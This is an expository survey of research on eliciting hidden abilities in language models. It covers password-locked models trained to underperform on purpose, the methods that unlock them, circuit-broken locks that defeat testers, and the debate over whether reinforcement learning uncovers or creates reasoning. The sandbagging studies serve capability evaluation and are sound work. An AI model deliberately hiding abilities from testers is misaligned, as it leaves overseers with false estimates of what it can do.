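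A method's success can be measured by how much of the gap it closes between a locked model's scores without and with the password. If the model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the score to 40% without using the password has recovered 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

Like Harding and Sharadin, Greenblatt and colleagues don't credit a model with an ability that the prompt supplies, such as translating French when the prompt includes a French–English dictionary.

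### How many examples open a lock

The most successful method was fine-tuning the locked model on correct answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving competition mathematics problems, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer is more informative than a letter. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, while a complete program shows the model much more about the kind of answer the tester wants.

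The quality of the examples limited how much ability the researchers could recover. When they used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its full ability, however many examples they added. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and a test of that kind could leave part of an ability hidden for the same reason.

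Fine-tuning on one category of mathematics problems also restored performance in the rest, and training on mathematics could restore programming in a model with both abilities locked. This worked even when each subject had its own password. The model seems to have learned something closer to a general rule to answer badly than a separate rule for each subject, so correcting it in one subject undid most of the locking in the others.

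### Rewards in place of examples

Nobody could write good examples of an ability beyond human level, but a tester might still recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried training on graded answers, using a simple form of reinforcement learning. The locked model attempted 640 problems, a program marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers trained the model on the 64 best answers. They repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults in code, but worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution.

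This training depends on a few early successes. If 1% of the answers are correct, the first round of 640 contains about six correct ones, and training on them makes the next round slightly better. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, there is a 6% chance that the first round contains any, so the program will probably have nothing to reward. The same dependence matters in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning ability.

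### Opening a lock from inside the network

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning both recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered programming ability. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs, recovered neither.

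Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how the earlier researchers did it. At each layer, a network represents a word as a long list of numbers. Le and colleagues recorded these numbers while a locked model answered questions with and without the password, and used the average difference between the recordings to find a direction that separates the two states. At five chosen layers, they set the model's position along that direction to its usual value with the password and changed nothing else.

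On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on school science questions, about the same as fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password. Moving the activity in a random direction recovered almost nothing. In one model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, covers only 29% of that distance, and it recovered about a third of the gap on average.

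The method also worked on three locked models built for programming, where it recovered 92% to 105% of the gap. On a general-purpose model, it recovered only 39% of the gap in programming and made the model's normal code worse.

Despite these results, the method is a weaker test of an unfamiliar model than fine-tuning, which needs correct answers but not the password. To find the direction, Le and colleagues needed recordings of the model with its ability switched on. Two to five pairs were enough, but an outside tester without the password wouldn't have any. Without the password, the researchers recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge.

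Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They compared how the heads' activity varied together when a model answered honestly and when a prompt told it to answer badly, then switched off the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. In four models, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered scores on honest answers by at most 1.25 points. The benefit varied greatly. With five solved examples in the prompt, switching off the heads raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on MMLU from 20% to 47%, but Mistral-24B's only from 16% to 19%.

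They also tested locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had made from two versions of Mistral. One pair had an ordinary password lock. The other pair had a further round of training, called circuit-breaking, that disrupted the network's internal activity whenever the password was missing. The table lists accuracy without the password.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
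|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Tester writes the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the ordinary locks, putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as Niyigaba and colleagues' trained adjustments, or better, without any training. Also switching off attention heads added less than 1.5 points. Niyigaba and colleagues stress that their adjustments far outperformed fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may have done badly because it had too few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues' other comparisons used as few as four to sixteen.

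How researchers lock a model also affects which method recovers its hidden abilities. Solved examples in the prompt unlocked Hofstätter and colleagues' models. For MMLU, however, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their model to answer badly even after a correctly solved example. They found that solved examples were sometimes not enough to unlock it. A ranking of methods from one set of locked models may therefore not hold for another.

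### Abilities that stayed hidden

Experiments with circuit-broken models show that a determined attempt at elicitation can miss an ability that is certainly there. Le and colleagues built one of these models and confirmed that it scored within four points of its ceiling when given the password. Without the password, their elicitation method recovered none of the performance gap, and fine-tuning and the other methods recovered at most 19% of it. A tester who didn't know about the password would have seen several methods fail, which would have wrongly suggested that the model lacked the ability.

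The choice of score can hide this kind of failure too. On Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model, the new steering method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when scoring counted only the answer letter the model rated highest. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share of the gap recovered in coherent answers was 35%. Someone who needed a page of working instructions would get little use from a model that could only pick the right letter.

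### How a planted lock differs from a natural gap

A lock that researchers add deliberately may be easier to undo than a gap in performance that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained a model to do the task especially well just before locking it, so the good behaviour was recent and easy to restore. Some of the locks were also fragile. On two of the four main tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on the weak model's answers, which should have reinforced the lock. This effect was too small to explain the main results.

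To test whether a lock is harder to remove when it is built in from the start of training, the researchers trained small models of 18 million parameters from scratch to do well only when given a password. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Without the password, the models were trained to behave as if half of the 32 functions did nothing. These locks could still be removed, but doing so took two to four times as many examples as removing locks added later by fine-tuning. This supports the main result, although a toy task with 32 functions is very different from a skill such as finding flaws in software.

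Natural gaps can also have different causes from the gaps in locked models. In a locked model, a single learned rule separates bad performance from good, so examples from one subject can unlock another. Le and colleagues found the same pattern inside the network, where a direction taken from school science questions also unlocked hidden answers about hazardous biology. But a direction taken from a model that had only been told to answer badly recovered nothing from a password-locked model. GPT-3's poor arithmetic involved no such rule, and no internal switch could have supplied the written steps it needed. Experiments on locked models also don't measure what a model could do with better tools or scaffolds.

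### An ability that formed before prompts could reach it

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden abilities that nobody had planted. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. None of the pictures contained a small blue circle, so to draw one, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

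Researchers saved copies of five models throughout training and asked each copy to draw a small blue circle. With an ordinary prompt, some of the models could draw it almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never managed it. Two other methods worked in all five models from about 6,000 steps. In one, they strengthened the part of the network's internal activity that represented "blue". In the other, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing the values for red, green and blue from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7.

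The extra push towards blue gave the model information about what to draw, so it might have supplied the ability. But the same push failed before about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model had to learn to separate colour from size first. In another experiment, the researchers took the component that reads the prompt from a fully trained model and put it into copies from earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same stage as the other two methods. This indicates that from about 6,000 steps on, training mainly connected the prompt to an ability that was already there.

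The gap was much longer with photographs of celebrities. Park and colleagues left pictures of women wearing hats out of the training set. Changing the network's internal activity began to produce such pictures at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed to produce them after 2 million. Anyone who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that it couldn't combine the two properties.

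These were small image models, most of them trained on artificial pictures 32 pixels wide, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often more complicated than size and colour. Their claim that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly is a hypothesis. The experiment does show that, even when nobody has trained a model to hide an ability, the model can acquire it at one point in training and ordinary prompts may elicit it only much later, or never.

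### How little training is enough

Researchers can test for hidden abilities in a language model by measuring how little they need to change the model to make it perform well. They cannot check these abilities against a simple known rule such as "size and colour are separate".

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), a study led by Elizabeth Donoway, researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters in each model and kept the others fixed. Training just 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with every parameter trained. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across several kinds of task and model, including models trained to reason at length.

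A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 200 bytes, about the length of a long sentence. That is far too little to contain a course in science or mathematics, so the rest of the network must have held most of the knowledge behind the improvement. But 200 bytes could easily be enough to teach a model the right answer format, so some of the recovered half may be a gain in format alone, as in some of the GPT-3 tests. The "up to half" figure also describes the best cases.

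### Separating eliciting from teaching

Parameters are a rough unit because training may use only a fraction of what each one can hold. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

They describe the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions. She needs very few bits to send an answer if the model already gives it a high probability, and more if it doesn't. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers usually take fewer bits.

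If a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, sending that answer costs

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x) \text{ bits}.$$

An answer with a probability of one quarter costs two bits, and an answer that is certain costs nothing. Let $\theta_{i-1}$ be the weights just before training on example $i$, let $\theta^*$ be the final weights, and let $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ be the average cost of an answer to a new question after training. With $n$ training examples, the *excess description length* is

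$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

It is the number of bits Alice sent while the model was learning, minus the number she would need to send the same number of new answers using the finished model. The difference is what the model absorbed from the examples and can use on new questions.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In the first case, it already has the ability, and four examples are enough to show it what to do. In the second, it has to learn the subject and improves steadily until it is certain of every answer. In the third, the answers are random, so there is nothing to learn.

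| Case | Bits to send 1,000 answers | Final cost of a new answer | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ability, clear after four examples | 8 | 0 bits | 8 bits |
| New ability, learned steadily | About 1,000 | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits |
| Random answers | 2,000 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models have the same starting score and the same final score, so an ordinary before-and-after test could not distinguish them. But their excess description lengths differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

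The information may also accumulate differently. If a task depends on 50 separate facts and each example shows one at random, a model will need about 225 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues expect the amount absorbed per example to rise as the model nears full coverage, then fall once new examples repeat what it knows. If the model already has the ability, most of the gain should come at the start.

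*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on language models of several families and sizes, using tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The measure is a better way to decide whether light fine-tuning counts as elicitation than an arbitrary limit on the number of examples.

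However, a low value suggests an existing ability only if the model's performance has also improved a lot. The value is also near zero if the model learns nothing, as with the random answers, or if training fails to bring out an ability it has. Rare skills add little to the total. If a new rule saves one bit per answer but applies to only 1% of questions, it adds 0.01 bits per example, even if those are the questions a safety tester cares about.

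The value also depends on the training method, because a better method may extract more from the same examples. Learning the answer format can produce a rapid early gain that looks like the discovery of an existing ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Elicitation without human answers

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no human answers. They gave a base model a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and had it judge which were true. They then fine-tuned the model on those judgements.

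The method starts by labelling about eight claims true or false at random. A program then goes through the others, adding or changing one label at a time, and prefers labels that the model finds easy to predict from all the rest. Labelling everything "true" would be perfectly predictable, so the program also penalises contradictions. Two different answers to the same problem, for example, cannot both be correct. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

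$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D),$$

where $P$ measures how well the model predicts each label from the others, $I$ counts the contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Without training, the models often did no better than chance. After training on their own labels, they did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging mathematics solutions and recognising common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues thought this looked too good to be true, so they repeated the work after deleting the correct labels from the file. One of them also reproduced the findings independently with different code.

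In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. After training on its own labels, it was right about 80% of the time, as often as when it was trained on correct labels. Five human judges averaged 60% on a sample of 100 examples, and models given human labels did worse. The result is good evidence that the ability was already in the model, because nobody supplied the answers. However, the researchers did supply a description of the task and the rule against contradictions, and they needed correct labels afterwards to confirm that the method had worked.

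The method depends on the model arriving at the same idea the researchers have in mind. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun" and asked a 70-billion-parameter model to judge which of two poems was better. A model of that size can certainly detect the word, but it did no better than guessing because nothing in the task pointed to that preference.

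## Whether reinforcement learning uncovers reasoning or creates it

Reasoning models raise the question of hidden ability on a much larger scale than the laboratory experiments do. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. It solved 44.6% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and the full o1 solved 74.4%. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that is not a reasoning model.

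If base models already had the reasoning ability, reinforcement learning closed an elicitation gap, and testers might have predicted the improvement from tests on base models. They could not have done so if the training created the ability. Outsiders can't run o1's base model, so researchers have studied the question on smaller open models.

### Training on checkable answers

Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on people's judgements of which answer was better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many reasoning tasks don't need those judgements, because a program can check the result.

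1. The model receives a problem and writes several solutions, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. In the version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
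4. It adjusts the model's weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. It gives solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, a weight of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

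The model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, as did the locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained on graded answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason why ordinary training may never get beyond what the base model can already do.

### What base models solve in hundreds of attempts

If training only makes rare solutions common, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@$k$ before and after training, for $k$ up to 1,024. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

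| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning almost tripled the score for a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model given many attempts solved 23 of the 30 problems. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

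They also tested a model trained by distillation, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. It stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. The test can therefore detect a wider range of ability when a model has one, which makes the result for reinforcement learning more convincing.

However, Yue and colleagues overstate the case when they write that base models consistently overtake trained ones. In their own comparison of six training algorithms, every trained model slightly beat the base model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. Three of the six were also slightly ahead on the new olympiad problems. These leads, of about a point or less, are too small to show that training added anything, but they don't show a loss either. A clear loss appeared when training ran longer.

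### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model might therefore catch up partly by luck, with reasoning that doesn't support its answer.

To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that a model could easily guess, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The GSM8K result is reassuring, but guessing matters most on AIME, and six problems are too few to settle the question.

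Programming is a better test because a faulty program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of checks by chance. In one group of programming problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those. This shows that reinforcement learning added little. It doesn't show that the ability came from the base model, because the starting model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

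Luck can also inflate a trained model's score. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to make a model's written reasoning support that answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the more favourable view stated in its title. If that is right, counting only soundly reasoned answers would help the trained models in the comparison.

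### Sampling in place of training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement from base models without any training. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning concentrates a model on solutions that were already likely, a different way of sampling could have the same effect. They aimed to draw each text with a probability proportional to $p^4$, where $p$ is its usual probability under the model. A solution that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

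Nobody can calculate this for every possible text, so their program approximates it. It writes a solution in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there and compares the two versions. It usually keeps the version to which the model assigns a higher probability, but sometimes keeps the other. It repeats this rewriting step ten times per block and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

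A simpler way to favour likely text is to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the model prefers probable tokens. But this takes into account only the probabilities of the next token. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, while another leads to two solutions with 25% each. A low temperature favours the second opening, because its total is 50%. Karan and Du's method can favour the first, because it leads to the most likely complete solution.

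They compared the methods on math problems (MATH-500), programming problems (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA). These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

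The new sampling method came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training had not covered. Lowering the temperature alone recovered two-thirds of the gain on MATH-500. The largest reported lead, 60 points on HumanEval, is less impressive because it is over a failed training run. Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2% with the new sampling and 13.4% after reinforcement learning, down from 21.3% before the training.

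The result did not carry over to harder problems when Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the same sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for standard sampling and 23.1% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. More of its solutions ended in repetition or without an answer. Even on MATH-500, it closed only 18% of the gap to the trained model. Part of the disagreement arises because Zhang and colleagues' baseline, standard sampling, already used a lowered temperature. But even measured from Karan and Du's own low-temperature score, their method closed 61% of the remaining gap with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

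### Choosing the right step

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where training had changed the model. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, this mixture solved 18.4% on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one.

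The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps once the direction had been chosen for it. But solutions average 6,217 tokens, so 4% of one is about 250 choices, and the trained model could have contributed a lot through those. When the researchers instead used the base model's own first choice at the same kinds of places, after the trained model's usual opening word, the score was only 14.7%.

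That opening word, "Alright", raised the base model's score to 13.2% by itself. Other habits were harder to copy. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions cut the score to 4.5%. The rule interrupted sound reasoning and mistakes alike.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests a similar idea by changing the network's internal activity. A base model writes the text, while signals from a reasoning model determine when to strengthen the activity behind a particular kind of reasoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use abilities the base model already has. But the researchers had fitted the added activity patterns to predict what the reasoning model would write, so the patterns may have given the base model some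 of the reasoning model's ability.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The base model and the reasoning model shared much the same internal pattern for backtracking, but steering them by strengthening that pattern made only the reasoning model backtrack. Training apparently gave an existing part of the network a new use.

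### A thousand worked solutions

Small training sets offer another kind of evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when a program made the model reason longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. They argue that a few good demonstrations are enough if the model learned the necessary mathematics in its main training and has room to write out its reasoning. The paper compares this score with 6.5%, but that figure belongs to an earlier model fine-tuned on far more data, not to LIMO's own starting model, so the difference doesn't measure what the 817 examples added.

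*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the 1,000-example result that the ability to reason was already latent in the model. Just over half of those examples had correct final answers, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working more than new mathematics. But a Google reasoning model wrote all the solutions, so the training was a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues found could extend a model's range. The choice of problems also mattered, since picking 1,000 at random or taking those with the longest solutions gave much worse results on AIME. If the model had only needed to see that long reasoning was wanted, the longest solutions should have worked well.

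One long solution can contain thousands of tokens, so excess description length would be a better guide to what the examples taught than the number of examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily need many problems either. In *LIMR* (2025), training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 when they assigned rewards at random. It gained 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong answers and 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't teach a model mathematics.

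They attribute this to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update, which keeps training stable. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a 90% probability can never reach the upper limit, because that would take it above 100%, but it can reach the lower one. The limit therefore restrains decreases in this token's probability more than increases, so random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This helps if the model's usual approach is good.

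The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues report that rewards like these often brought no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, two other open model families. Some of the improvement may also come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, about as much as lowering the temperature did in Karan and Du's test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training.

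The training may instead uncover memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to test problems that had leaked into the models' training text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces gains from uninformative rewards to shortcuts for recalling such answers. Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) that these rewards can help even without leaked problems. They used data that is not listed among the published training sources for Qwen2.5-Math, although that list may be incomplete.

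The random-reward result is therefore mainly a finding about Qwen, and the 1,000-example result also comes from a Qwen model. But Yue and colleagues found their pattern in Llama-3.1-8B too, and Zhang and colleagues' token replacement recovered 86.5% of the gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.2-3B, though they did not test that model on AIME.

### The case that training creates abilities

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills a model already sometimes gets right, until the model can combine them into reasoning it could not do before. This is plausible because errors compound over many steps. A base model that gets each of ten steps right 40% of the time can sometimes do any one of them, but it completes all ten only about once in 10,000 attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is less than 3%. If training on shorter problems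 raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes the ten-step problem 35% of the time.

This also answers the objection that a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, because it can practise the parts on easier problems, where it earns rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes a related approach, which adds outside structure to the training so that hard problems begin to produce useful rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), whose full title claims that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

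Yue and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, the best-known paper claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Their own results seem to suggest the opposite, since the model solved a narrower range of problems as training continued. But their longest run in that experiment was 450 steps on a single set of mathematics problems, so it can't rule out gains from longer or more varied training. When they had the model write 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight, its score at 128 attempts improved slightly, though the base model still overtook it. They left open whether more training on a larger scale would change that.

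Zhang and colleagues' mixture of the trained and base models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The trained model's choices were more useful in the base model's solutions, which were more varied, than in its own. The mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never write.

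These experiments don't settle what happened inside o1 or its successors. The models in these direct comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and companies can train on many more problems for much longer. The Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* favours the uncovering view, but says that later training can also teach new skills. It adds that it is hard to tell whether a skill is entirely new, because the model's original training text may have included it.

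### How the budget changes the answer

Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow. Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems show how the comparison changes with the number of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
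| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt. The base model needed about four attempts to match one by the trained model, and about 16 to match four. With 256 attempts each and a reliable way to recognise the right answer, the trained model could solve no more overall than the base model.

Most users are closer to the second case. An answer that appears once in a thousand samples counts as latent ability if enough samples are drawn, but users can't pick it out without a checker. Muennighoff and colleagues tried voting instead, taking the most common of up to 64 answers from their starting model, but this never matched the version they had fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning uses the checker during training, so users can get a right answer more often without one.

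A user may never see a model's rare success, but a developer can reward it and make it common. If elicitation can include reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems, much of the resulting ability counts as part of the base model's underlying capability. If elicitation is limited to prompts and sampling, some of that ability doesn't count, as the failure of Karan and Du's sampler on AIME suggests.

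### Could testers have predicted the rise?

If the uncovering view is right, repeated sampling could have given a warning before September 2024. A tester who found that a model solved 10% of olympiad problems in one attempt and 69% in 256 attempts would have known that the 10% figure was a poor guide to what better training might achieve. Researchers had already used this method, known as pass@$k$, to test programming models in 2021.

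The base model's results would still have given only a vague warning of what training could do. After 450 training steps, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28.3% of new problems in one attempt, far below the 69.1% that its base model had solved within 256 attempts. A tester could have inferred from the higher figure that the one-attempt score had room to rise a lot, but not how much it would rise with training, or when. The warning would also have been useful mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

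If training builds new abilities from old ones, sampling the base model could give false reassurance. In the ten-step example, 256 attempts would usually all fail, even though a developer was close to getting the model to complete the task. A tester would do better to measure the model's success on each step, or to run a small amount of reinforcement learning and see how quickly scores improve.

Evidence from later base models can also make the 2024 rise look more predictable than it was. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and its training text may include solutions written by reasoning models. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, two months before o1-preview, so it better shows what a tester could have found in advance. Yue and colleagues' result for its 8-billion-parameter version supports the view that reinforcement learning uncovers reasoning, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone could have forecast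 the scores of a much larger private model.

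## How large the gap is, and whether it is shrinking

Each case so far covers one model and a few tasks, and many became known because the gain was large. To estimate the usual size of the elicitation gap, researchers have to compare many methods or try the same methods on many tasks. They also need a common unit, because ten extra points on a mathematics exam may represent a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz.

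### Measuring gains in training computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training computation as that unit. They surveyed five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each method, they asked how much more training computation would have improved the score by the same amount. Let $C$ be the computation that went into the model, and $C'$ the computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the enhanced score. Then

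$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as training with five times the computation.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, looking for cases where a smaller model that used a method beat a larger one that didn't. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 26 times as much computation to train (175/6.7). The gain from the examples was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. The table lists some of their other estimates.

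| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training cost | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
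| Fine-tuning to browse the web (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Scaffold that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions | 0.3% | Unchanged |

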